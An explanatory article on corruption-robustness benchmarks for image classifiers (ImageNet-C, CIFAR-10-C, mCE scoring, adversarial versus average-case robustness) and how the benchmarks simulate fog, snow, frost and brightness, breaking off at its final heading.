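# Common-corruption benchmarks for image classifiers, and whether training on simulated weather helps with real weather

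## What is corruption robustness, and how does it differ from adversarial robustness?

Corruption robustness measures how often an image classifier still gives the right answer when noise, blur, fog, snow or some other defect degrades the photograph. Adversarial robustness measures how often it stays right when somebody slightly alters the photograph to fool it. The same model can do well on one measure and poorly on the other, but Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, complained that researchers had come to use "robustness" as if it meant only the adversarial kind.

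### Classifiers and clean accuracy

An image classifier takes a photograph, stored as a grid of numbers, and returns one label from a fixed list. Modern classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, an algorithm runs labelled photographs through the network and makes small changes to the parameters to reduce the loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability.

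Most of this research uses two collections of photographs, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The version of ImageNet used for classification has 1,000 classes, about 1.28 million training photographs, and 50,000 validation photographs, which usually serve as the test set. The photographs vary in size, so researchers commonly scale and crop them to 224 by 224 pixels. CIFAR-10 has ten classes (airplanes, cats, ships and so on) and 60,000 images, 10,000 of them for testing. Each image is only 32 by 32 pixels, so experiments take less computation.

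Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a model classifies correctly. In symbols, with $f$ for the classifier, $x$ for an image, $y$ for its true label and $D$ for the source of the test images, it is

$$P_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\big(f(x)=y\big).$$

Hendrycks and Dietterich measured the accuracy of both networks on ImageNet test images. AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the field's turn to deep learning, classifies 56.5% correctly, and ResNet-50, a standard design from 2015, classifies 76.1% correctly.

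Judging a model by its clean accuracy assumes that the photographs it meets in use resemble those in its training set. Training reinforces any cue that lowers the loss on the training images. If the fine texture of feathers is enough to tell two birds apart, the network may come to depend on it alone, and a little blur or haze then removes that texture. Training does not penalise this dependence, because the training photographs are sharp.

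Accuracy can drop even when the test images are undamaged. ImageNetV2 is a second test set, collected by repeating the procedure behind the original. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 78 ordinary ImageNet models on it, and every one scored lower than on the original test set. People do about equally well on both sets, so unreadable photographs probably don't explain the drop.

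### The average case and the worst case

A corruption is a change to an image, made without regard to the classifier, that degrades it but leaves its subject recognisable. Take a set $C$ of corruptions and write $c(x)$ for the image $x$ after corruption $c$. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\Big[P_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\Big].$$

The inner part is ordinary accuracy on a test set with one corruption applied, such as fog. The outer expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages that accuracy over the whole set of corruptions. The ImageNet-C benchmark uses 15 types of corruption, each at five severity levels.

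The average should weight each corruption by how often it occurs in the world, but nobody knows those frequencies. Benchmarks instead weight every corruption on their list equally, so the result depends on the list. For example, *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) uses the same formula but averages over 19 corruptions, so its figures are hard to compare with an average over 15.

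For adversarial robustness there is no list. Let $\delta$ be a small change to the pixel values, and let $b$ be a budget that caps its size. Adversarial robustness is accuracy under the worst change that the budget allows:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le b}\;P_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big).$$

Read literally, this formula uses a single $\delta$ for the whole test set, but researchers nearly always mean that the attacker can choose a different $\delta$ for each image. This is a harsher test, because an image counts as a success only if the classifier labels it correctly under every allowed change. An adversarial example is an input that fails this test because someone has altered it slightly and deliberately so that a particular model misclassifies it.

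The double bars in the formula stand for a measure of size, usually $\ell_\infty$ ("L-infinity") or $\ell_2$. The $\ell_\infty$ size is the largest change to any single pixel value, and a typical CIFAR-10 budget is 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. The $\ell_2$ size is the Euclidean length of the whole change, and the usual CIFAR-10 budget is 0.5. Spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image (32 × 32 pixels, three colours), a change of that length moves each number by about two steps out of 255, which few people would notice.

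An invented example shows the effect of averaging. Suppose a test set has ten photographs, each with ten altered copies, and a model misreads exactly one copy of each photograph, such as the foggy copy of the first and the blurred copy of the second. It is right on 90 of the 100 copies, so its average accuracy is 90%. If an opponent can choose which copy of each photograph to submit, they will pick the misread one every time and the model will score 0%. If all ten mistakes had fallen on one photograph instead, both the average and the worst-case score would be 90%. The worst-case score depends mostly on how the errors are spread across photographs, which the average doesn't measure.

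Real models can look much like the first case. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard that scores models on both kinds of robustness. Its CIFAR-10 model trained with no special defence has a clean accuracy of 94.78%. That accuracy falls to 73.46% when averaged over the benchmark's corruptions and severity levels, and to 0.00% under the worst change with an $\ell_2$ size of at most 0.5.

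A change of two brightness steps can do more damage than a simulated snowstorm because an attacker can make many small shifts add up. Suppose the classifier's preference for the right label were a weighted sum of the 3,072 pixel values, with weights of equal size but mixed sign. If every value shifts up or down by a small amount $\varepsilon$ at random, most of the effects cancel, and the sum typically changes by about 55 (the square root of 3,072) times $\varepsilon$ times the size of one weight. An attacker who knows the signs of the weights can make every shift push the sum the same way, which changes it by 3,072 times $\varepsilon$ times the size of one weight, about 55 times more. Close to any given image, a neural network often behaves enough like a weighted sum for this attack to work.

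Attackers find the signs with calculus. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image gives, for each pixel value, the direction in which a small change makes the model's answer worse. The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step of size $\varepsilon$ in that direction everywhere:

$$x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big),$$

where $L$ is the loss and $\theta$ stands for the parameters. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats smaller steps of this kind, and after each step it pulls the image back inside the budget. Both attacks need access to the model's insides. Fog has no such access.

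Corruptions can also change pixels by more than the attacker's budget allows. A white haze, for example, can move a dark pixel by a hundred steps or more. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) points out that common corruptions keep an image's true label even when the change in pixel values is large. If every corruption fitted inside the budget, adversarial robustness would be a lower bound on corruption robustness, since a model that withstands the worst allowed change withstands all the others. Because some corruptions exceed it, a guarantee at 8/255 doesn't establish how a model will perform in fog. Good average accuracy in fog doesn't guarantee robustness at 8/255 either. Only experiments can show whether improving one kind of robustness tends to improve the other.

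Corruption robustness can also be measured more reliably than adversarial robustness. Accuracy on a fixed set of corrupted images can be computed directly, and a second run gives the same result. Computing adversarial accuracy exactly is impractical because finding the worst change to an image is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in general. Researchers instead run attacks and count the images the model still classifies correctly. This gives only an upper bound, because a stronger attack might fool the model on more images, and many published defences have turned out to be weaker than their first tests suggested. Croce and colleagues therefore run four different attacks in sequence on every model they list, which took 11.8 hours on one graphics processor for one large CIFAR-10 network.

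Which score matters depends on the use. Someone trying to get a banned picture past an automatic filter is an opponent who can submit any digital file, so the worst-case score matters more. A car's camera in a snowstorm faces no opponent, so the average score is the more natural measure, provided that the simulated corruptions resemble real ones, though Croce and colleagues warn that they may not.

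### Training on altered images

Data augmentation means training on altered copies of the training images, alongside or instead of the originals. Random cropping and mirroring are so common that researchers treat them as part of ordinary training. Weather-like augmentation adds simulated fog, rain, snow or frost. The copies keep their labels, so a foggy picture of a dog is still labeled "dog", and training pushes the network somewhat toward cues that remain visible in fog.

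Adversarial training is the corresponding method for the worst case. The model trains on adversarial examples, which the training program generates afresh as the model changes. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as two nested problems:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}\,L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big],$$

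where $S$ is the set of changes within the budget. The inner problem is the attack: for each image, find the change that raises the loss most. The outer problem is ordinary training on the results. In each round the program runs PGD against the current model, then updates the parameters so as to lower the loss on the altered images, and the next round's attack faces the updated model. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks in their tests, where ordinary networks often fall to zero. Data augmentation replaces the inner maximum with a random draw, so it inherits the strengths and weaknesses of an average.

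### Synthetic and natural shift

A distribution shift is a systematic difference between training images and test images. Taori and colleagues divide these shifts by origin. A synthetic shift comes from editing existing images, for example by adding simulated fog to a sunny ImageNet photograph. A natural shift arises in unedited photographs, such as those taken on a foggy morning. Synthetic shifts are convenient because the experimenter has the same scene with and without fog, already knows the label, and can increase the fog by a fixed amount. Real fog comes with different light, different roads and perhaps fewer pedestrians, so it is hard to tell which of these caused a drop in accuracy. Natural shifts also include many unrelated to weather, such as ImageNetV2 and a set of household objects photographed in unusual places.

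### Detection, segmentation and the weather problem

Much of the evidence about real weather comes from driving, where a single label for a whole photograph is of little use and two other tasks matter more.

- Object detection means drawing a box around each object in an image and naming its class. Its standard score, mAP (mean average precision), counts a predicted box as correct if it overlaps a true box of the same class by enough, combines for each class how many predictions were correct with how many real objects the model found, and averages over the classes.
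- Semantic segmentation means assigning a class, such as road, car or sky, to every pixel. Its standard score, mIoU (mean intersection over union), takes for each class the pixels that the prediction and the truth share, divides by the pixels that either of them assigns to the class, and averages over the classes.

If 100 pixels show a pedestrian and a model marks 100 pixels as pedestrian, 50 of them correctly, the overlap is 50 and the union is 150. The score for that class is therefore one third. Both scores run from 0 to 1 (or 0 to 100), and higher is better. Neither is comparable with classification accuracy, so a three-point gain in mIoU is not equivalent to a three-point gain in accuracy.

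Most training photographs show clear conditions, because people usually take pictures in such conditions, but cameras on cars have to work in any weather. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has been investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne obscurants. In the crashes that the agency reviewed, the system failed to detect that its cameras had degraded, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. This suspected defect differs somewhat from misreading a foggy image, though in several of the crashes the system also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. The investigation was still open in July, when NHTSA's *Information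 Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) described glare, fog and airborne dust as relatively common in driving. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) reported that its driverless cars handled rain, fog and sandstorms, while the company was still working on snowier winter weather.

Collecting and labelling photographs in every kind of bad weather is slow and expensive, while adding fog with a program costs almost nothing. But does a test on simulated weather rank models in the same order as real weather would, and does training on simulated weather make a model better in real weather? The answers could differ. Simulated fog that is too even might still cause more errors in weak models than in strong ones, and so be a useful test, but a network trained on it could adapt to the even haze and do no better in real fog. Conversely, crude fog might be a poor test but still help in training if it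 makes a network rely less on fine texture.

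## What do ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C contain, and how is a model scored?

ImageNet-C contains 75 corrupted versions of the ImageNet validation set, one for each of 15 corruptions at five severity levels. CIFAR-10-C is the equivalent for the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Hendrycks and Dietterich released both with their 2019 paper. Their main score for ImageNet-C, mean corruption error (mCE), compares a model's errors with those of AlexNet.

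### The 15 corruptions and the four extras

The corruptions fall into four groups. Each group also has one extra corruption, which researchers can use to tune a method before testing it on the main ones.

| Group | The 15 test corruptions | Extra, for tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise | speckle noise |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
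| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness | spatter |
| Digital | contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression | saturate |

Hendrycks and Dietterich picked defects that turn up in ordinary photographs. Gaussian noise resembles the grain of a low-light picture. Shot noise imitates the randomness in how light reaches a sensor, and impulse noise scatters wrongly coloured pixels as bit errors would. Zoom blur imitates a camera moving quickly toward its subject, and an elastic transformation stretches or squeezes small patches of the picture. The program varies some effects between images, so the fog is different in every photograph. The severity levels range from changes that hardly matter to ones that nearly destroy the picture.

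The "weather" group is loosely named. It includes brightness, which represents changes in daylight and lowers accuracy much less than fog or snow, and frost, which represents ice crystals on a lens or window rather than in the air. None of the 15 corruptions is rain. The closest is spatter, an extra corruption that covers parts of the picture as drops of rain or mud on a lens would. A good average over the weather group may therefore be largely due to brightness, and it doesn't measure performance in rain.

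CIFAR-10-C follows the same plan at 32 by 32 pixels. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P*, posted one file per corruption, containing the test images at each severity in order from 1 to 5. The four extra corruptions are in the same folder as the other 15. rbalestr-lab's *CIFAR-10-C*, a documentation page, describes the suite as 19 corruptions at five levels, or 950,000 images, so someone might average over all 19 without knowing that four were for tuning.

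A companion suite, ImageNet-P, consists of short sequences in which a photograph changes slightly from frame to frame. Its main score is based on how often a model's predicted label changes within a sequence.

### Corruption error and mCE

Some corruptions are much harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by AlexNet's errors on the same images. Write $\bar{E}_c^{f}$ for the error rate (one minus accuracy) of model $f$ on corruption $c$, averaged over the five severity levels. The corruption error is

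$$\mathrm{CE}_c^{f}=\frac{\bar{E}_c^{f}}{\bar{E}_c^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}},$$

and mCE is the average of the 15 corruption errors:

$$\mathrm{mCE}^{f}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\mathrm{CE}_c^{f}.$$

Researchers usually write both as percentages. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. A model can score above 100, as SqueezeNet, a very small network, did in 2019 with an mCE of 104.4.

A corruption error is not the share of images that a model gets wrong. To recover that share, multiply by AlexNet's average error. ResNet-50's corruption error for fog is 66, and AlexNet gets 81.9% of the foggy images wrong, so ResNet-50 gets about 0.66 × 81.9%, or 54%, wrong. Its error on clean images is 23.9%. The same sum for the whole weather group gives:

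| Corruption | AlexNet's average error | ResNet-50's corruption error | ResNet-50's average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 86.7% | 78 | about 68% |
| Frost | 82.7% | 75 | about 62% |
| Fog | 81.9% | 66 | about 54% |
| Brightness | 56.5% | 57 | about 32% |

Simulated snow nearly triples ResNet-50's error rate, while brightness adds only about eight points. The model's average error is about 54% over ImageNet-C's four weather corruptions (snow, frost, fog and brightness), and about 61% without brightness.

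Hendrycks and Dietterich say that any baseline could replace AlexNet, but the choice affects how much weight each corruption gets. AlexNet gets 56.5% of images wrong on brightness, so one more percentage point of error there adds about 1.8 points to the brightness corruption error (1 divided by 0.565). On impulse noise, where AlexNet gets 92.3% wrong, it adds only 1.1. mCE therefore gives slightly more weight than a plain average to the corruptions on which AlexNet has lower error.

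### Relative mCE

A model with high clean accuracy starts with an advantage on corrupted images, since it makes fewer mistakes to begin with. To separate this from the damage that corruption does, Hendrycks and Dietterich subtract each model's clean error first:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c^{f}=\frac{\bar{E}_c^{f}-E_{\mathrm{clean}}^{f}}{\bar{E}_c^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}-E_{\mathrm{clean}}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}}.$$

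Relative mCE is the average of a model's relative corruption errors over the 15 corruptions. Each one is the model's increase in error from clean to corrupted images, as a percentage of AlexNet's increase. On fog, ResNet-50's error rises about 30 points (from 23.9% to 54%) and AlexNet's rises 38.4 points (from 43.5% to 81.9%), so ResNet-50's relative corruption error is 79.

Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, clean error fell from 43.5% to 23.9% and mCE fell from 100 to 76.7, but relative mCE rose slightly, to 105.0. VGG-19, which came between them, had a relative mCE of 122.9. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded in 2019 that years of better architectures had barely changed corruption robustness itself, and that the lower mCE mostly reflected better clean accuracy.

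This average combines results that vary widely by corruption, even among the weather types. ResNet-50 lost less accuracy than AlexNet to fog (79) and brightness (62), about the same to snow (101) and frost (97), and far more to elastic transformation (146) and JPEG compression (132). The same paper does report progress with ResNeXt-101, a larger relative of ResNet-50, which had a relative mCE of 80.1.

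A model that guesses at random would have a relative mCE of 0, because corruption can't make it any worse. Relative mCE therefore only makes sense alongside clean accuracy or mCE.

### The rule against training on the test corruptions

Hendrycks and Dietterich allow researchers to train on the ImageNet training set and any other images. Researchers may also use ordinary augmentation, such as cropping and mirroring, and distortions from outside the benchmark, such as uniform noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask them not to train on the benchmark's own corruptions, or to say so clearly if they do. They wanted to measure how well a model handles corruptions that are new to it, as people easily handle a new photo filter. If a model trained on the 15 benchmark corruptions, its score would instead measure how well it had learned the specific programs that generate them.

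When a network is trained on one of the benchmark's corruptions, leaving that corruption out of the average score is not enough if similar ones stay in. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) trained an Inception v3 network, a standard design, on ImageNet photographs with added Gaussian noise. Its accuracy on the benchmark's Gaussian noise was 67.5%, against 40.3% for the same network with ordinary training. They left that corruption out of their overall average, which still rose by 7.6 points, from 45.0% to 52.6%. But shot noise and impulse noise look a lot like Gaussian noise, and accuracy on each of them rose by more than 28 points. On the nine other corruptions they managed to run in this set-up, the average gain was only 3.0 points.

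The four extra corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturate) are meant for tuning. A researcher choosing how strong to make an augmentation can try settings on them, then run the 15 test corruptions once at the end.

The same applies to simulated weather. If a model does well on the benchmark's fog after training on it, that is hardly evidence that it can handle real fog, or even fog simulated by a different program.

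### Leading scores in 2025 and 2026

The lowest ImageNet-C score from these two years appears to be 19.6, from DINOv3, an image model with about 7 billion parameters that Meta trained without labels. For the test in *DINOv3* (2025), Meta kept the network fixed and trained only a linear classifier on top of it, using ImageNet labels. Its clean accuracy was 88.4%. The next best model in the paper's comparison, PEcore, scored 22.7 on ImageNet-C. DINOv3's much larger training set probably accounts for a good part of the gain.

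DINOv3's figure of 19.6 is almost certainly an mCE, because the leaderboard *Domain Generalization on ImageNet-C* lists the score of its predecessor, DINOv2, as an mCE. If DINOv3's error on every corruption equalled its clean error of 11.6%, dividing by AlexNet's error on each corruption and averaging would give an mCE of about 15, not far below 19.6. For ResNet-50 the same calculation gives about 31, but its actual mCE is 76.7. Simulated corruptions now reduce the best models' accuracy fairly little, at least when averaged over all five severity levels. Even if 19.6 were a plain error rate, corruption would raise DINOv3's error by only eight points on average, compared with about 37 for ResNet-50.

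Networks of a more usual size still have a much higher mCE. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a training method that favours the parts of a network whose output changes least when the image is corrupted. The method lowered the mCE of ConvNeXt-base, a modern convolutional network, from 53.6 to 50.7, and that of ResNet-50 from 76.7 to 72.4. Clean accuracy fell by about one point in both cases.

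Recent figures on CIFAR-10-C are harder to rank. In *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025) got up to 78.3% accuracy from a ResNet-101, averaged over the 15 corruptions at severity 5. They were studying whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, not trying to set a record. Their models also used test-time adaptation, in which the network keeps adjusting itself to the unlabelled test images as they arrive. Because the network learns from the corrupted images, its score measures something different from that of a fixed network that has never seen the corruption.

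### Why published scores are often hard to compare

Nam and colleagues used only the highest severity level, as do many others who study adaptation. *Position Aware Layer Queries for Test Time Training in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports a headline result of 53.0% accuracy on ImageNet-C at severity 5. *Later Is Better* (2026) tests on two newer corruption suites at severity 5, using a subset of 5,000 images.

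A score at severity 5 can be very different from an average over all five severities. Ford and colleagues tested their ordinary Inception v3 on the contrast corruption in the released ImageNet-C files. Its accuracy was 62.5% at severity 1 and 3.4% at severity 5, with an average of about 36%. When accuracy is that close to zero, a worse model can't score much lower. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that edit a model's internal representation of an image, leaves out severity 5 because the damage often hides the object. If that is right, some images at that level are too damaged to count as corruptions.

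Others report plain accuracy or error instead of mCE. This is normal for CIFAR-10-C, but it causes confusion for ImageNet-C because mCE and average error are both percentages where lower is better. Working back from the 2019 figures, ResNet-50's average error over the 15 corruptions is about 61%, so its accuracy is about 39%, while its mCE is 76.7. Yang and colleagues report an mCE of 76.7 for ResNet-50 in one comparison and a baseline accuracy of 39.2% in another comparison in the same paper, very probably for the same network. Converting exactly between mCE and average error or accuracy requires the error on each corruption.

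The list of corruptions varies too. *CORE-STACK+* (2026), a paper on combining several models, computes mCE over 19 corruptions, so the extras meant for tuning count as part of the test. *Adapting Without Gradients* (2026) also uses all 19 in its CIFAR-10-C evaluation. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) is a benchmark for models that answer questions about images. Its "mCE" covers 49 corruptions and uses a reference model other than AlexNet, so a value of 62.9 there is not comparable to 62.9 on ImageNet-C.

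A ResNet-50's baseline mCE can vary with the codebase used to train it. Hendrycks (2021), in *The Many Faces*, reported an mCE of 80.6 for a ResNet-50 trained with a different codebase, about four points worse than the usual 76.7. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018), in *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness*, warn about this on the page that accompanies the benchmark's code. Their leaderboard for ResNet-50 networks, last updated in 2022, includes a method with an mCE of 74.3. That is 2.4 points better than the usual baseline, but the method's developers started from a network at 80.6, so the actual gain was 6.3 points.

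The gap can be even wider when other researchers retrain a method. AugMix, which trains on blends of several altered copies of each photograph, has an mCE of 65.3 on that leaderboard and 72.8 in the comparison by Yang and colleagues, both with a ResNet-50. That 7.5-point difference is bigger than the improvement from most new methods, so a gain measured against the same researchers' own baseline is more informative than a leaderboard rank.

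Image size also affects the score. DINOv2's largest model has an mCE of 28.2 on the public leaderboard and 24.1 in the DINOv3 comparison. *DINOv2* (2023) used images 224 pixels wide, while the later comparison used 448. The larger images are probably the main reason for the difference, though other details of the set-up may have changed.

### The effect of the saved JPEG files

Hendrycks and Dietterich saved ImageNet-C as lightly compressed JPEG files, so, as they acknowledge, an image with Gaussian noise also has a little JPEG damage. Ford and colleagues found that this matters a great deal. They tested the same networks on the released files and on images they had corrupted in memory with the benchmark's own code and never saved.

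The Inception v3 network trained on Gaussian noise got 57% of images right at the highest level of that noise when it was added in memory, but 10% on the released files, which are JPEG-compressed. People can hardly see the difference between the two versions. In one example, the network labelled the uncompressed picture "space shuttle" with 99% confidence and the compressed one "submarine". The drop in accuracy is probably because JPEG compression discards fine detail, which alters the pattern of the noise, and the network had adapted to one exact pattern.

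The files also changed the comparison between models. In memory, the network's accuracy on fog, averaged over the five levels, was 59.9% with ordinary training and 54.0% with noise training, so noise training appeared to harm the classifier in simulated fog. On the released files, the accuracies were 52.4% and 52.3%, so noise training appeared to make no difference.

Hendrycks and Dietterich strongly prefer the saved files to corrupting images in memory, because then everybody tests on identical images. But the saved ImageNet-C files are slightly compressed, so the benchmark tests each corruption together with that compression, and images corrupted in memory make a somewhat easier test. CIFAR-10-C avoids this problem because its images are stored as plain arrays of numbers. TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, provides a version of ImageNet-C that builds the images on the user's own computer.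 Its developers fixed the random choices so that every rebuild gives the same result, but a later release also corrected the order of cropping and resizing and the way the files were encoded, so scores from the first release may not match later ones.

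## How do the benchmarks simulate fog, snow and frost?

Hendrycks and Dietterich's paper describes each weather effect in about one line, so the recipes below follow an adapted version of the ImageNet-C code in YAMLE, a machine-learning library. YAMLE's developers list three changes: their version accepts other image sizes, drops an adversarial attack, and computes motion blur differently. The weather settings for the three lowest severity levels also match those in another augmentation program on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and code.

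All four weather programs work only on pixel values, which are scaled from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). They use no information about what the photograph shows or how far away anything in it is.

### Fog

The program begins by making a cloud map $P$, a grid of random grey values with one value for each pixel. It uses the diamond-square algorithm, a method for generating random landscapes in which height here becomes the brightness of the fog:

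1. Start with a 256 by 256 grid and set one corner to zero. The edges wrap around, so all four corners count as the same point.
2. Give the centre of the square the average of its four corners, plus a random amount.
3. Give the midpoint of each side the average of its four nearest filled points, plus another random amount.
4. The grid now divides into four smaller squares. Repeat the last two steps on each of them with smaller random amounts, and keep going until every pixel has a value.
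5. Subtract the lowest value and divide by the highest, so that the map runs from exactly 0 to exactly 1.

A setting called the decay controls how quickly the random amounts shrink. At severity 1 the decay is 2, and the random amounts shrink to a quarter of their size each round, which leaves a smooth haze. At severity 5 the decay is 1.4, and the amounts only roughly halve each round, so the fog has more fine detail and looks patchy.

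The program then adds the map to the photograph. Write $J$ for the original image, $m$ for its brightest value and $c$ for the fog strength. The output is

$$I=(J+cP)\,\frac{m}{m+c}.$$

The fraction on the right scales the sum back down so that it never exceeds $m$. Many photographs contain something close to pure white. With $m=1$ the formula becomes

$$I=\frac{J+cP}{1+c}=tJ+(1-t)P,\qquad t=\frac{1}{1+c},$$

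because $c/(1+c)$ equals $1-t$. The output is a weighted average of the photograph and the cloud map, and the weight $t$ is the same at every pixel. On ImageNet-C, $t$ falls from 0.40 at severity 1 ($c=1.5$) to 0.25 at severity 5 ($c=3$), so even the mildest fog removes 60% of the original contrast.

If two neighbouring pixels have values 0.6 and 0.2 where the cloud map is 0.5, severity 5 changes them to 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.525 and 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.425. The difference between them drops from 0.4 to 0.1. Colours fade by the same factor because the program adds the same grey value to a pixel's red, green and blue values.

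Fog mixes the photograph with a cloud map, much as another ImageNet-C corruption, contrast, mixes it with the photograph's average colour. At severity 1, both keep a weight of 0.4 on the original. If the cloud map were flat, the two corruptions would differ only in the colour they mix in, so a training method that helps with one will probably help with the other.

Dark photographs get less weight. At severity 5, the weight is 0.5/3.5, or about 0.14, if the brightest value in the picture is 0.5, compared with 0.25 if the brightest value is 1.

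### Real fog depends on distance

The standard physical model of fog has almost the same form:

$$I=Jt+A(1-t),\qquad t=e^{-\beta d}.$$

Here $A$ is the brightness of the light the fog scatters toward the camera, $d$ is the distance from the camera to whatever the pixel shows, and $\beta$ is the fog's density. Droplets scatter away a fixed fraction of the light in every metre, so $t$, the share that gets through, falls exponentially with distance.

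In fog with an extinction coefficient $\beta$ of 0.03 per metre, visibility is about 100 metres (the distance at which 5% of the light gets through). A pedestrian 10 metres away keeps 74% of their contrast, a car at 50 metres keeps 22%, and a sign at 100 metres keeps 5%. The benchmark's fog at severity 5 would leave all three with 25%, as if they were all 46 metres away.

This matters a lot for ImageNet, where the subject is often close to the camera. A dog two metres away in the same fog would keep 94% of its contrast, and mainly the background would fade. Cutting the dog's contrast to 25% would take a visibility of a little over four metres, and matching even severity 1 would take about six and a half metres. The benchmark's fog is therefore much denser than ordinary fog for nearby subjects, though not for distant ones.

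The cloud map also differs from real fog in colour. In daylight $A$ is roughly constant and fairly bright, while $P$ ranges from black to white. At severity 5, a pixel value of 0.6 becomes 0.9 where the map is 1 and 0.15 where the map is 0. Real fog can be patchy too, but its thin patches let more of the scene through, whereas dark patches in the benchmark's fog hide as much of the scene as bright ones.

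*3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (Kar, Yeo and colleagues, 2022) makes the simulated fog depend on distance. It uses a depth map, which gives the distance at every pixel. Some datasets include measured depth, and for ordinary photographs a separate neural network estimates it from the image. The program then computes $t$ at each pixel from the physical formula, so distant objects fade first, and a larger $\beta$ gives a higher severity. The depth map also allows effects that a flat overlay can't produce, such as focus blur that affects only objects outside the focus range. Sakaridis and colleagues had already used the physical formula in 2018 to add fog to driving photographs, in order to train segmentation models for real fog.

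Errors in the depth map carry over to the simulated fog. If the network mistakes a window for a distant landscape, for example, the fog over the window will be too thick. Networks that estimate depth from a single photograph also usually rank objects by distance more reliably than they estimate distances in metres, so the visibility that the simulated fog represents may be quite uncertain.

### Frost

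The frost program is the only one of the four that uses real weather. It picks a photograph of frost, cuts out a random piece $F$ of the right size, and adds it to the image:

$$I=aJ+bF.$$

The program cannot store values above 1, so it clips them to 1. For ImageNet the weights $(a,b)$ run from (1, 0.4) at severity 1 to (0.6, 0.75) at severity 5. They always add up to more than 1, so frost tends to brighten a picture as well as cover it, and bright areas can lose all their detail to clipping. For CIFAR-10 the program first shrinks the frost photograph to a fifth of its size, because a full-size ice crystal could fill a picture 32 pixels wide.

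YAMLE's code lists six frost photographs but picks at random from only the first five. YAMLE's developers don't list this among their changes, so the original program very probably has the same error. The program on Hugging Face picks from all six. TorchUncertainty's *FrostImages*, a collection of photographs for adding frost to pictures, contains only five.

ImageNet-C has 250,000 frosted images (50,000 photographs at five severity levels), so if the slip is in the original, the frost in all of them comes from crops of five photographs. Five are enough to test models that have never seen them, but a network trained on the frost corruption could learn those photographs instead of learning to handle ice in general.

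### Snow

Snow has the longest recipe, and seven numbers control it at each severity level:

1. For each pixel, draw a random number from a bell curve. At severity 1 the curve has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3.
2. Enlarge the grid of numbers, three times at severity 1, so that single specks become blobs.
3. Set every number below a threshold to zero. The threshold is 0.5 at severity 1 and 0.85 at severity 5.
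4. Blur the remaining blobs along one random direction, which turns them into streaks.
5. Whiten the photograph.
6. Add the streaks to the whitened photograph, then add them again after turning the layer upside down. A half-turn doesn't change the slant of a streak, so the second copy looks like more of the same snowfall.

Raising the severity adds fewer flakes than one might expect. Before the enlargement smooths them, about 9% of the random numbers pass the threshold at severity 1, 12% at severity 3, and 16% at severities 2, 4 and 5. The flakes do get brighter and the streaks longer, but the whitening step also does a lot of the damage. It computes

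$$J'=kJ+(1-k)\max(J,\;1.5g+0.5),$$

where $g$ is the grey version of the pixel and $k$ falls from 0.8 at severity 1 to 0.55 at severity 5. For a grey pixel at severity 5, this works out as $1.225\,g+0.225$. A pixel of 0.2 becomes 0.47, and a pixel of 0.6 becomes 0.96. Anything above about 0.63 turns pure white before a single flake has landed on it.

The benchmark's fog reduces all contrast by the same factor. The whitening in its snow slightly increases the contrast among dark pixels and wipes out the detail in bright ones, so a white dog disappears well before a black one.

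### Brightness and spatter

To brighten a picture, the program describes each pixel by its hue, its saturation (how strong the colour is) and its value, which is the largest of its three colour numbers. It then adds a fixed amount to the value, from 0.1 at severity 1 to 0.5 at severity 5, and caps the result at 1. At severity 5, greys of 0.2 and 0.4 become 0.7 and 0.9, so the difference between them stays the same, but greys of 0.6 and 0.9 both become white. Much of an object's shape remains visible, which probably explains why brightening reduces classifiers' accuracy much less than fog or snow does. The corruption never darkens a picture, so it doesn't cover dusk or night.

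Spatter is the extra corruption closest to rain on a lens, but it resembles rain only at severities 1 to 3, where the program draws pale turquoise drops to represent water. At severities 4 and 5, it draws brown mud instead.

### The same recipe in different programs

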